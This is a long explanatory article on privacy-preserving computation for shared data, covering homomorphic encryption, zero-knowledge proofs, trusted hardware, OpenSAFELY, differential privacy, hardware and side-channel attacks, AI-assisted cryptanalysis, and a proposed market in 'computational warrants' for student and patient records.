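The 20 and 30 are called noise. Without them, anyone who guessed a few of the hidden digits could subtract them and find 1,009 as a common factor of what was left. But noise grows with every operation. The two original encrypted numbers leave remainders of 23 and 34. If the company multiplies the encrypted numbers, the product leaves a remainder of 23 × 34 = 782, which ends in 2, as the correct answer, 12, does. If it then multiplies by the encrypted 4 again, the remainder should be 782 × 34 = 26,588, but a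 remainder can't be larger than the key. The hospital would get 354 instead and read off a 4, when the correct answer, 48, ends in 8.

Gentry's solution was bootstrapping. The hospital also publishes its secret key in encrypted form. Before the noise gets too large, the computer runs the decryption procedure as an encrypted calculation, with the encrypted key as an input, so the message is never exposed. The output is a new encryption of the same message, and its noise comes only from the steps of the decryption procedure. If the procedure is short enough that the noise leaves room for another operation, the computer can alternate between calculating and refreshing the encryption indefinitely. Cryptographers have to assume that publishing an encrypted copy of the key is safe. The refresh is also slow, and Sunscreen, which makes a compiler for this kind of encryption, avoids using it to move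 data around because it is "much more expensive" than the alternative.

0xPARC is building a platform for such calculations on graphics processors, and calls the goal "Pure Computing", meaning computation that doesn't irreversibly share the information it uses. The method fits Isolarii's rule because the company doing the work can read neither the records nor the answer. But whoever holds the key can read everything. If the hospital keeps it, the drug company has to wait for the hospital to decrypt each result. If several hospitals contribute, they can split a joint key so that decryption needs all of them, which brings back the problem of collusion. The encryption also doesn't show whether the company ran the program it agreed to run.

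### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In one of the simplest, a prover convinces a verifier that the prover knows a secret exponent. Suppose the two work with powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every 11 steps. The prover's secret is 7, and the public value is 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23.

1. The prover picks a random number, 5, and sends 2⁵ = 32, or 9 modulo 23.
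2. The verifier sends back a random challenge, 3.
3. The prover replies with 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, or 4 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2⁴ equals 9 × 13³ modulo 23. Both are 16.

The reply doesn't give away the 7, because the prover mixed in a random number that the verifier never saw. An impostor could prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges, so would usually fail. (With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trial and error, and real systems use far larger ones.)

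gubsheep describes the general version, the zkSNARK, as a proof that any chosen piece of code ran correctly on secret inputs. A hospital could first publish a digital fingerprint of its records, which fixes them without revealing them. It could then run the drug company's program itself and prove to the company that the answer came from that program and those records. A regulator or a journalist could check the same proof.

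The proof lets outsiders check a computation they can't watch, but it doesn't separate holding the data from computing on it, because here the hospital does both. A company that computes on encrypted records could also use such a proof to show the hospital that it ran the agreed program.

A proof of this kind doesn't show that the records are true. A hospital that fingerprints falsified files can still prove a correct calculation on them, so the company has to trust whoever collected the data. Some widely used proof systems also depend on secret numbers from an initial set-up, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

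### Trusted hardware

The remaining method lets a processor work on readable data and tries to stop the machine's owner from looking. The chip sets aside a protected region, usually called an enclave, and encrypts its memory. The process has four steps:

1. The operator loads the agreed program into the enclave, and the chip computes a fingerprint of it.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation.
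3. The hospital checks the signature, and checks that the fingerprint matches the program it approved.
4. The hospital sends its records in a form that only this enclave can decrypt. The program runs and releases the result.

This is usually much faster than computing under encryption because the chip does ordinary arithmetic on unencrypted numbers. But the hospital has to trust the manufacturer to have designed the chip well and kept the signing keys safe. *The 5 Levels of Secure Hardware* (Konstantopoulos, 2024), a post for the investment firm Paradigm, places hardware whose security depends on "proprietary supply chains" at the lowest of five levels. Researchers have also broken into enclaves, sometimes with physical access to the machine. Relying on enclaves would make the plan dependent on a few chip companies, although it is meant to reduce dependence on a few technology companies.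 This may be why Isolarii also wants open silicon.

### Sending the program to the data

Several working systems and prototypes already leave data where it is stored and run the computation there. They rely less on advanced cryptography than the plan might suggest.

*Enabling Personal Dataflow Sovereignty via Bolt-on Data Escrow* (Zhu and Castro Fernandez, 2024) describes a data escrow for phones, a trusted intermediary that runs an app's code on the user's data and gives the app only the output. The app's developer writes a command with two parts: ACCESS, a database query for the data the app needs, and COMPUTE, the code to run on it. Castro Fernandez told the University of Chicago that they "send the computation to the data." A weather app, for example, could have the escrow reduce the phone's location to a rough region before sending it to a forecasting service. The user would approve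 that specific use, whereas today's prompts let the user decide only whether the app may have the location at all.

The researchers built a prototype for Apple's systems and examined ten open-source apps, most of them popular, including Signal, Wikipedia and DuckDuckGo. They found that the escrow could handle most of the ways these apps used personal data. Tests on a laptop with up to 100,000 contacts or photos showed very little slowdown. Zhu and Castro Fernandez point out that open-source apps are a biased sample, because their makers care about transparency. Signal, for instance, already matches users' contacts inside secure hardware.

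Their design works best for one person's data and a program the developer is willing to show. If an app combines many people's data, as a live traffic map does, or uses an algorithm the company wants to keep secret, the prototype has to send the company a copy of each user's data, with permission. These are the cases Isolarii most needs, since a drug trial involves many patients and AI companies rarely publish their models. *Data Station* (2023) describes an earlier escrow that does combine data from several owners, but the owners have to send their data to the escrow, which then holds all of it. Users of either system must trust the escrow's operator, which in the phone version would be Apple.

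OpenSAFELY applies the idea to family doctors' records in England and has produced much more research. According to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group that builds it, earlier efforts to copy records into a central database caused such alarm that three million people opted out of research. OpenSAFELY leaves the records in the data centres of TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS), the companies that already store them for doctors.

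A researcher writes the analysis using randomly generated dummy records with the same structure as the real ones. In a companion article, the Bennett Institute (2025) explains how the code then goes to both companies' data centres, where software translates it for each database and runs it. The researcher can see the tables and graphs but never the records. Before any result leaves, at least two trained people check that it couldn't identify a patient. OpenSAFELY reports that these checkers finish most requests within a week. A public log lists each run, and researchers must eventually publish their code.

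The first major study, published in July 2020, used data up to early May. Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *OpenSAFELY*, linked the records of 17,278,392 adults to 10,926 deaths from COVID-19. Men's risk of death was 1.59 times women's after allowing for age, illness and other factors. Existing illness and deprivation explained only a small part of the higher risk among Black and South Asian people. Only two of the researchers ran code on the platform, and no patient-level data left TPP's systems. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024), in *OpenSAFELY*, reported that the platform covered more than 99% of England's population by 2024. OpenSAFELY (2026) counted over 200 projects and 100 published outputs by spring 2026.

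OpenSAFELY achieves this using readable rather than encrypted records, from which the companies have removed names and other direct identifiers. Some developers and lead researchers at Oxford can see these records while building the tools, according to the data statement in *Ursodeoxycholic acid and severe COVID-19 outcomes in a cohort study*. The platform's staff warn that someone could still recognise a person in them. Patients therefore have to trust the two companies, a small group at Oxford and the people who check the results. OpenSAFELY is good evidence that one party can hold data while another uses it on a national scale without better cryptography, at least where a public body can find operators whom people trust.

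The arrangement also depends on money and contracts. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) announced in February that researchers could apply to study subjects other than COVID-19, at £25,000 per project. But Optum's records had been closed to researchers since at least January, pending a funding agreement with NHS England, which runs the health service. TPP alone held records for about 40% of the population in 2020. According to OpenSAFELY (2026), NHS England's contract for the service was due to expire in November 2026, and in January officials were trying to speed up its renewal.

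Three American public universities are trying to build something closer to Isolarii's technical vision. San Diego State, Arizona State and Utah have $5 million from the National Science Foundation to spend five years developing PARAPET, a shared service for computing on encrypted research data. Quintana's *The U joins two other universities on $5M NSF grant* describes how PARAPET might also train AI. Each institution would train a copy of a model on its own data and send only the changes in that copy to PARAPET, which would average them into a central model. This approach, called federated learning, normally requires participants to train in step, and developers of language models have seldom used it.

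*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for data owners to train parts of a language model separately. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each fragment of text to a few of the model's sub-networks, called experts, and combines their outputs. Each data owner starts with the same public model, freezes it and trains one new expert alongside it. The frozen model acts as a common reference, so that experts trained separately can later work together. The owner keeps the data and shares only the expert and a list of numbers that the router uses to identify the kind of text the expert suits.

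The team, led by the Allen Institute for AI, tested this with a public model of 7 billion weights and seven added experts in subjects such as mathematics, news and computer code. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the combined one, a gain of about 24%, although the paper's abstract gives 41%. Most of the gain came from subjects the public model was weak in. The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, while the score on nine general multiple-choice tests rose only from 68.7 to 70.8.

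Keeping the data apart lowered performance modestly in a smaller trial with four experts. FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the same data together scored 51.5 using about twice as much computing. When both used the same amount of computing, FlexOlmo did slightly better. Shi and colleagues also showed that deleting an owner's expert withdraws that owner's contribution. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

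Deleting an expert is far easier than removing data from an ordinary model. But the researchers assembled the "closed" datasets themselves to simulate private data, and no hospital or publisher took part. An owner would also need enough text and computing power to train an expert, and each expert in the experiment was trained on 50 billion word fragments. An owner who hands over an expert has to trust the model's operator to delete it when asked. The expert may reproduce a little of its training text, so withholding the files doesn't keep the data completely private.

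### Who would be the court?

Isolarii calls its rule a "separation of powers for computation", which recalls constitutions that divide government between a legislature, an executive and courts. According to *The Classic Concept*, a chapter on the American system, the American founders combined separation with checks and balances because they shared Montesquieu's view that human nature is both good and bad. The president can veto a law, Congress can withhold money, and the courts can overrule both.

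Splitting custody from use creates one such check, since the holder of the data can refuse a computation. The user has no equivalent power over the holder. If a university refused to let a critic study its admissions records, cryptography would give the critic no way to appeal. The split is more like an accounting rule than a constitution. Companies prevent a lot of fraud by not letting the employee who approves a payment also make it.

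A government can also take away the data holder's veto. Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that under UK law each doctors' practice controls its patients' records. But *How to activate the OpenSAFELY analytics platform* states that the law requires practices to activate access. Ali, a trainee family doctor, also warns of a proposal to shift control over records from clinicians to politicians. Requiring access may well serve patients here, because OpenSAFELY is unusually careful, but a government could use the same power for a worse system.

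Someone also has to decide whether the data was used legitimately. Suppose a university lets a company study a drug's side effects, and the company uses the results to set insurance prices. A proof can show which program ran, but not what the company did with the results or whether a patient who lost insurance deserves compensation. Isolarii's summary of the separation names someone to hold the data and someone to compute on it, but nobody to judge between them.

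Existing systems tend to give this job to an organisation that already has another role. In the Chicago design, Apple's reviewers would check that an app's code matched its stated purpose, though Apple also runs the store and sells its own apps. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) raises a similar objection to AI agents that run on personal computers. If the vendor writes the agent's permissions and can revise them, it keeps power even when the computation moves to the owner's machine.

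In OpenSAFELY, NHS England controls the data, funds the service and decides which projects may run. The people who check results are more like judges, but they rule only on whether a table could identify someone. As outside checks, NHS England must consult two doctors' organisations before adding information from other services, according to the patient leaflet *NHS OpenSAFELY* (2025), and anyone can read the public log, although exposure is not itself a penalty. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the privacy group medConfidential complains about another project, which trained a model on NHS records, saying that researchers are working around patients' choices and that the organisation at the centre faces no consequences.

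Courts and data protection regulators are the obvious candidates to oversee these computations, since they are independent of both sides and can impose penalties, but they are slow. Bartz v. Anthropic took about two years to reach a final settlement. A university ethics board could act faster, but it works for the institution that holds the data. Any overseer would need the power to stop a computation before it produced a result, because no court can make a company forget an answer it has already received.

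## How safe and how costly is this kind of computing?

The computations Isolarii has in mind differ greatly in how much computing they require. Adding up secret numbers takes little, while running a language model on encrypted text in late 2026 took roughly 10,000 times as long as running it normally. Encryption also leaves some risks, because both a correct answer and the way a computer fetches the data can reveal a secret.

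### Running a model on encrypted text

With homomorphic encryption, a hospital could use a company's language model to process a patient's notes without the company seeing them. The hospital would send the notes encrypted and decrypt the reply itself.

You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, timed the first half of this job. Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, read an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments, about 100 words in total) in 94.5 seconds on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor. Eight H100s took 25.3 seconds, which is less than four times as fast, because many steps have to wait for earlier ones. An H100 would need perhaps 10 milliseconds to read the same prompt unencrypted, which is where the rough figure of 10,000 comes from.

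Computing time is falling quickly. Only two months earlier, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had reported 366.4 seconds for their system, Themis, and 1,651.9 seconds for their adaptation of a 2025 method, using the same model, prompt length and type of processor. Much of the time goes to functions such as division and exponentials. The encryption scheme can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers, so engineers must replace these functions with long polynomials, then repeatedly refresh the encrypted numbers as noise builds up.

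Writing a reply takes longer still, because the model has to run again for each new token. *Cachemir* (2026) estimates just under 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on an A100, an older Nvidia processor, by adding up measured times for the model's parts. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take more than five hours.

Dedicated chips may help. In early 2026 Intel demonstrated one called Heracles, which it said was about 1,000 to 5,000 times faster than one of its server processors at basic encrypted operations. Graphics processors are also far faster than server processors at this work, so the gain over the systems above would be much smaller.

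*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that much of the overhead in secure multiparty computation comes from communication between the computers. Faster processors therefore bring only limited gains when the network is the bottleneck. PUMA, a system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-weight model.

### Proving what a model did

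Proofs now require much less computation than encrypted computing does. *DiFR* (November 2025) described zero-knowledge proofs as impractical for language models in production. It cited an earlier estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 18 days.

A year later, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported a proof of a 32-billion-weight model's work on 4,096 tokens. The proof took 92.5 seconds, about 50 times as long as the computation itself, and cost 6.4 cents on one graphics processor that rents for $2.50 an hour. You et al. tested encrypted computing on the same type of processor. Reading 128 tokens with a model a quarter of the size took 85.3 seconds and cost about 5.9 cents. Per token, the proof was about 30 times cheaper than encrypted computing.

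Sable has two drawbacks for a hospital. It isn't zero-knowledge, so a proof reveals some of the values inside the calculation. Solberg recommends it for auditing models whose weights are already public. Sable also works only on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, so that every rounding step is exact. This version's top-ranked next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions.

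FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, does keep the model's weights secret. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 and an overhead of 72 to 94 times normal use. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes a customer about 17 seconds to check. Solberg points out that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply.

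According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), this work aims to let users check that a reply came from the model the provider claims. Those users already know what they asked, but a hospital running a company's model on its own records would need to convince the company of the answer without revealing the records. It therefore couldn't adopt either system as it stands.

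### Trusted hardware is much cheaper

A processor with a protected region works on readable data, so it loses little speed and is the cheapest method for a hospital. Chrapek and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that language models on an H100 processed 4–8% fewer tokens per second with the protection switched on, and that the loss shrank for larger jobs.

| Method | Source | Task | Time | Cost relative to ordinary computing |
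|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | You and colleagues | 8-billion-weight model reads 128 tokens | 94.5 seconds | Roughly 10,000 times (estimate) |
| Multiparty computation | PUMA | 7-billion-weight model writes one token | About 5 minutes | Thousands of times (estimate) |
| Proof, not zero-knowledge | Solberg | 32-billion-weight model, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 41–50 times |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Pogorelec | 400-billion-weight model, 1,024-token requests | About 110 tokens per second | 72–94 times |
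| Trusted hardware | Chrapek and colleagues | Language models on an H100 | Close to normal | 4–8% lower throughput |

### What is practical now

Counts, totals and averages are already practical. Employers in Boston have used multiparty computation since the mid-2010s to add up their payrolls by sex and race without showing them to each other. Apple uses homomorphic encryption to help iPhones recognise landmarks in photos without revealing the pictures to its servers. Most medical and social research needs statistics of about this complexity, so Isolarii's plan could do a lot of good without an encrypted language model.

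Small AI models are becoming affordable too. BERT-Base, a 2018 model with about 110 million weights, can sort text into categories. You et al. ran it under encryption in 15 seconds on one H100 processor. At that speed, a hospital could have 10,000 short notes sorted on one processor in about 42 hours, for perhaps $100–150.

Training a frontier model on encrypted data is not feasible for now. Even Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Processing that text once in encrypted form, at 94.5 seconds per 128 tokens, would take one H100 about 350,000 years, and training requires roughly three times as much computing as processing alone. Meta trained the model on unencrypted text in about 150 processor-years.

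Proofs of training are closer to practical use because an auditor can check samples. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a sample of 512 tokens takes 15.7 seconds for a 125-million-weight model and 130.6 seconds for a 13-billion-weight one. The prover must also commit to the model's weights, which takes about two minutes per billion weights. Such proofs could help a university check how a company used the university's data, but they wouldn't keep the data from the company during training.

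### When the correct answer gives away a secret

Suppose a university lets a lender calculate the total debt of any group of students. The lender asks about 100 students and learns that they owe $2,310,000. It then asks about the same group without one student, Maya, and gets $2,273,000, so Maya must owe $37,000.

This problem can arise even when the cryptography works. The records could have stayed encrypted throughout, and the university could have proved both totals correct. A rule against questions about small groups wouldn't prevent it, because both groups are large. OpenSAFELY's human checkers look for such problems, but they are harder to spot when different customers ask overlapping questions months apart.

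Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much an answer can depend on any one person. Let M be a calculation that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ only by one person's record. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 1, Maya's record can make any answer at most 2.72 times as likely as it would otherwise be. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Maya had a large debt could be at most 73% sure after seeing the answer. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

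The usual way to meet this limit is to add random noise. The university first caps each debt at $50,000, so adding or removing one student changes the total by at most that much. It then draws a random number from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The distribution's scale, which is also the average size of the error, is the cap divided by ε, or $50,000 when ε is 1.

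The lender would still get two totals, but each would be off by $50,000 on average. The difference between them would be off by about $75,000, which hides Maya's $37,000. Honest researchers also have to live with the noise, and it hurts them far more when the group is small:

| Students | Average error in the total | Error per student |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,000 | $500 |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $5 |

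Differential privacy therefore works well for a state university system and badly for a rare disease with 40 patients. The cap also understates the debts of students who owe more than $50,000.

Repeated questions weaken the protection. If the lender could ask each of its two questions 100 times, with fresh noise each time, it could average the answers and estimate Maya's debt to within about $8,000. To prevent this, the university has to set a privacy budget, which is a limit on ε across all questions. In the simplest accounting, the university adds up the ε of each question and stops answering when the sum reaches the budget. If it wants to answer 100 questions with a budget of 1, each gets an ε of 0.01 and the average error in each total rises to $5 million. That is $500 per student in a group of 10,000, but $50,000 per student in a group of 100, which makes the answer useless. More careful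 accounting can reduce the noise, but it can't remove the limit.

The privacy budget complicates Jones and Tonetti's economic case for sharing data. The data may be nonrival, so that many companies can use it at once, but each question one company asks leaves less of the privacy budget for the next. The university would have to track one budget for all its customers, since two companies could pool their answers, and it would have to decide whose questions to answer.

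The noise also makes AI models worse. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights that it trained with differential privacy. It performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

### What a server learns by watching

Encrypted databases can leak information through the pattern of requests. Suppose a clinic keeps its encrypted records on a cloud company's server and opens record 4,812 every Tuesday, when its cancer specialist is in. The company can't read the record, but it can reasonably guess that the patient has cancer. Protected processors have the same weakness if the machine's owner can watch which parts of memory they use.

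*Protecting cloud data the moment encryption stops* (Cerf, 2026) describes oblivious computation, a defence that Ioannis Demertzis of the University of California, Santa Cruz, works on. It ensures that the server sees the same kind of activity whatever the user requests. The simplest version reads every record for every request, which is safe but very slow for a large database.

A better method, Path ORAM, stores the records in a tree and assigns each one to a random branch. To read one record out of a million, the computer fetches a whole branch, usually about 80 slots. It then moves the record to a new random branch and writes everything back with fresh encryption. The server gets a request for a random branch each time, even if the clinic keeps looking up the same patient.

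According to Cerf, Signal has used Demertzis's methods in its contact matching since 2021, the first large-scale use of oblivious computation. The methods could once handle only hundreds of megabytes and can now handle terabytes. Demertzis has a $630,000 grant from the National Science Foundation to extend them to petabytes, the scale a large research hospital might need for its scans and genomes.

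Homomorphic programs that process all the data in a fixed order don't reveal which records matter, but they have to do work on every record. Fan and colleagues' system doesn't address leaks through access patterns or other side channels, or servers that deviate from the agreed program.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on protected processors. A team led by KU Leuven built Battering RAM, a device costing about $50 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap and then TEE.fail, which worked on newer machines and cost under $1,000. The attacks relied on a compromise that chip makers had made for speed. The processors encrypted the same value at the same memory location identically each time, so someone recording the traffic could look for repeats.

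The Georgia Tech and Purdue attacks extracted the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations, which let a distant customer check which program is running. Anyone with such a key can sign a false attestation. A hospital might then send its records to an ordinary computer, believing it was protected.

Intel and AMD replied that their products weren't meant to withstand attacks by people with physical access to the memory. Nvidia takes a similar position. Its H100 white paper, quoted in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope. This limit is reasonable for a hospital that trusts its cloud provider and fears remote hackers, but it is a serious gap for Isolarii's plan, where the machine may belong to the very company the hospital wants to keep away from its records. The cheapest method therefore works best when someone neutral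 owns the machine and controls access to the building.

### AI and the mathematics underneath

AI began to find weaknesses in cryptography itself in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, effectively halved HAWK's key strength in 60 hours for about $100,000. Experts had studied the scheme for two years without finding the attack. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

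Two records for factoring RSA numbers followed in September. RSA is an old and widely used form of encryption that fails if an attacker can split a very large number into its two prime factors. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with an AI coding agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors, so the records come from better engineering and don't reveal a new weakness in RSA. Weis warned that many organisations could now break 1,024-bit keys. Most current systems use at least 2,048 bits.

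The methods in Isolarii's plan don't rest on factoring. Homomorphic encryption depends on a problem called ring learning with errors. In the basic version, someone picks secret numbers and publishes equations about them that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secrets are 4 and 7, and the arithmetic is modulo 23:

- 3 × 4 + 5 × 7 = 47, which is 1, but the published value is 2.
- 6 × 4 + 2 × 7 = 38, which is 15, but the published value is 14.

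An attacker who solves the published equations exactly gets 20 and 16, which are far from the secrets. With only two unknowns, the attacker could still find the secrets by trying every pair. Real systems use thousands of unknowns, and no publicly known method can solve the problem at the recommended sizes in a realistic amount of time. The "ring" version gives the equations extra structure, which makes the calculations faster but which an attacker might someday exploit.

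Like learning with errors, HAWK is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. But HAWK relies on a different problem, the difficulty of telling whether two lattices are the same one rotated, so the attack on it doesn't break learning with errors. The attack is still a warning of how much a single discovery could change. Designers typically aim for 128 bits of security, which means the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new attack halved the security to 64 bits, a large data centre could break the encryption.

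A hospital can also undermine its own encryption by sharing a decrypted answer. The systems that run language models use a scheme called CKKS, which leaves a little of the noise in the decrypted answer. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that someone with both the encrypted and the decrypted answer can use that noise to recover the key. A drug company that did the computation and then received the result would have both. The standard fix is for the hospital to add more noise before releasing the answer.

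Older zero-knowledge proof systems often use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Sable and FlashProve use hash functions, which turn any file into a short fingerprint and make it very hard to find two files with the same one. Neither the attack on HAWK nor the RSA records affects hash functions. The security of additive secret sharing doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve, so AI progress won't break it.

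Some of what the AI companies have found remains secret. In early December The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses that they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause. Because the findings are secret, outsiders can't tell whether they affect homomorphic encryption or the hash functions behind proofs.

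Breaking the cryptography in the future would do more damage to encryption than to proofs. If someone learns to forge a proof in 2040, the answers that hospitals proved in 2026 remain correct. But if the encryption is broken by 2040, a company that copied encrypted genomes in 2026 could then read them, and they would still reveal much about the patients and their children. This is a good reason to run the program where the records are kept, and to send even encrypted copies elsewhere only when there is no other way to do the work.

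## What is a computational warrant, and could a market in them work?

Even if a hospital or university can safely run other people's programs on its records, someone has to decide which programs to run, for whom and at what price. Isolarii proposes to settle this with a "computational warrant". Today, someone who wants data usually asks for access to it. Isolarii describes the permission a warrant would give as "you may use my information to do this particular thing that we have agreed".

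Something close to this already exists. In *A System to Manage Digital Rights Tokens*, Georg, Guo and Stewart describe Nautilus, a platform where people pool private data inside trusted hardware. Analysts buy tokens to run open-source code on the pool and receive the result, but neither they nor the platform's operators can read the data. The technology for a small market in warrants is therefore available. It is less clear whether buyers in such a market would ask the right people for permission or pay them a sensible price.

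### Licences, consent forms and search warrants

A data licence usually gives the buyer a copy of the data and a list of prohibited uses. If the buyer breaks the terms, the seller may never find out, and if it does, it has to sue. A warrant would leave the data with its holder, whose software would run only the program the warrant authorises.

People often sign research consent forms before anyone knows exactly what the research will be. Many organizations that collect medical samples, for example, ask for "broad consent" to future studies. A warrant would cover a single computation, so people would know much more about what they were agreeing to, but they would receive far more requests.

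The name comes from the search warrant, which a judge issues so that the police can search without the owner's agreement. A computational warrant depends on that agreement, but both kinds of warrant are precise. The US Constitution requires a search warrant to describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. The civil liberties group ACLU (2026) wants courts to apply this requirement strictly to digital data, with limits on categories and dates and a set procedure for the search. A computational warrant could build such limits into the program.

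Some newer search warrants name no suspect. A geofence warrant orders a company to disclose which devices were near a crime, and a keyword warrant, which devices searched for incriminating terms. Critics compare these warrants to the general warrants of the 1700s (Fan, 2024, *Big Data Searches and the Future of Criminal Procedure*). A computation over a million patients' records also names nobody in advance, but this matters little if the result is a total. If the program returned a list of patients who fitted a description, it would work much like a geofence warrant, but with no judge involved.

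### A hypothetical request for student health records

The plan's introduction doesn't list the terms of a warrant, but an invented case shows what they would need to cover. Suppose a hospital is testing a new asthma inhaler, and 600 of the participants are students at one public university. Half have the new inhaler and half have the old one. The hospital wants to know how many students in each group went to the campus clinic with an asthma attack in the following year. It knows who got which inhaler, and the university has the clinic's records.

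| Term | In this case | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The hospital's trial team | The university's software checks the team's digital signature |
| Which program | A script that matches the two lists and counts the students | A reviewer reads the script, and the software then runs only that version |
| Which data | Asthma visits by the 600 participants, for one year | Database permissions |
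| What result | Two totals, with a little noise added | The program, and a person who checks the output |
| For how long | One run, within 90 days | The software refuses later requests |
| At what price | $4,000, mostly for the review | A contract, with a third party holding the money until the run |
| Later use | Judging the inhaler, not setting insurance prices | A contract, regulators and courts |

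Software can enforce most of the table but not the last row, which the students may care about most.

*Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents* (Henderson and Prewitt, 2023) proposes an "escrow agent" to judge the likely consequences of a use of data beforehand. Neither side can evaluate an exchange without seeing something the other wants to keep private, so the agent, a neutral third party, would look at both the question and the answer before deciding whether to release the answer. It would own no data and would keep a tamper-proof log for auditors. In Isolarii's separation of powers, it would be something like a judge. But both sides would have to trust the agent a great deal, because it would see everything inside the escrow.

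A warrant would also have to satisfy existing law. In the United States, the records a campus clinic keeps on students generally fall under FERPA, not HIPAA. Where FERPA requires written consent, the form must specify the records, the purpose and the recipient, so a university's lawyers would already be familiar with three of the warrant's terms.

Permission is easy to define in the inhaler trial because the 600 students agreed to take part and could approve the follow-up when they enrolled. It is harder to define when a computation also reveals something about people who never agreed to it.

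### When one person's data reveals another's

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, show how a market in personal data can fail even when everyone sells voluntarily. In a version of their two-person example, Ann's and Ben's data is perfectly correlated, so anyone who knows one person's record can work out the other's. They could be siblings who carry the same genetic mutation. Information about each of them is worth $5 to a buyer. Ann puts no value on her privacy, while Ben values his at $20.

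The buyer offers Ann one cent, and she accepts. The buyer now knows about both of them and gains $10. Ben loses $20, so the sale leaves the three of them $10 worse off in total. Ben can refuse to sell his own record, but the buyer already has the information, so Ben might as well take a cent too. Someone who saw him do this could wrongly conclude that he never cared about privacy.

Most data is less closely correlated. In the model, a seller's price is the value of that person's privacy multiplied by the extra information that the sale reveals. If two people both value their privacy at v, and their characteristics have a correlation of ρ, the price each receives when both sell is

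p = v(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²))

With no correlation, this is v/2. If that is $50, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the price to about $22 each, so the buyer can get both people's data for about $44, less than one person's data alone would cost. (The formula assumes each record is an imperfect measure of the person, so the price doesn't quite reach zero even when ρ is 1.) At the same correlation, people sell even if they value their privacy at up to 2.8 times what the information is worth to the buyer. Competition between buyers doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse.

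Having more sellers weakens each one further. In the model in *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020), each person adds less to the overall picture as more people join, so a data company can pay each of them very little. The company often prefers to sell anonymous data about the whole market, so removing names doesn't restore anyone's bargaining power. Sharing data can also benefit others. Drivers who share their location help other drivers avoid traffic, and a market may produce too little data of that kind.

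A computational warrant doesn't fix this by itself. It limits what the buyer may do with Ann's data, but Ben isn't a party to it. Differential privacy doesn't fully protect him either, because it hides the effect of any single record but leaves general patterns visible. If a study of other people finds that people with Ben's age, postcode and shopping habits often have diabetes, an insurer can apply the finding to Ben without seeing his record.

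Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a trusted mediator who would collect everyone's data and, before passing on Ann's, remove whatever reveals information about people who don't want to sell theirs. In Ann and Ben's case, nothing would remain to sell. That is the best outcome here. Multiparty computation could in principle let several organisations do the mediator's job without any of them seeing the data. Acemoglu and colleagues leave aside whether people would trust a mediator in practice.

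### Bargaining as a group

If Ann and Ben could sell only together, they would turn the buyer down, because the $10 it would gain can't cover Ben's loss of $20. If the data were worth $15 per person, the buyer could pay $25, with $22 going to Ben and $3 to Ann, and all three would benefit. A group can take account of Ben's loss, which Ann would ignore if she sold alone.

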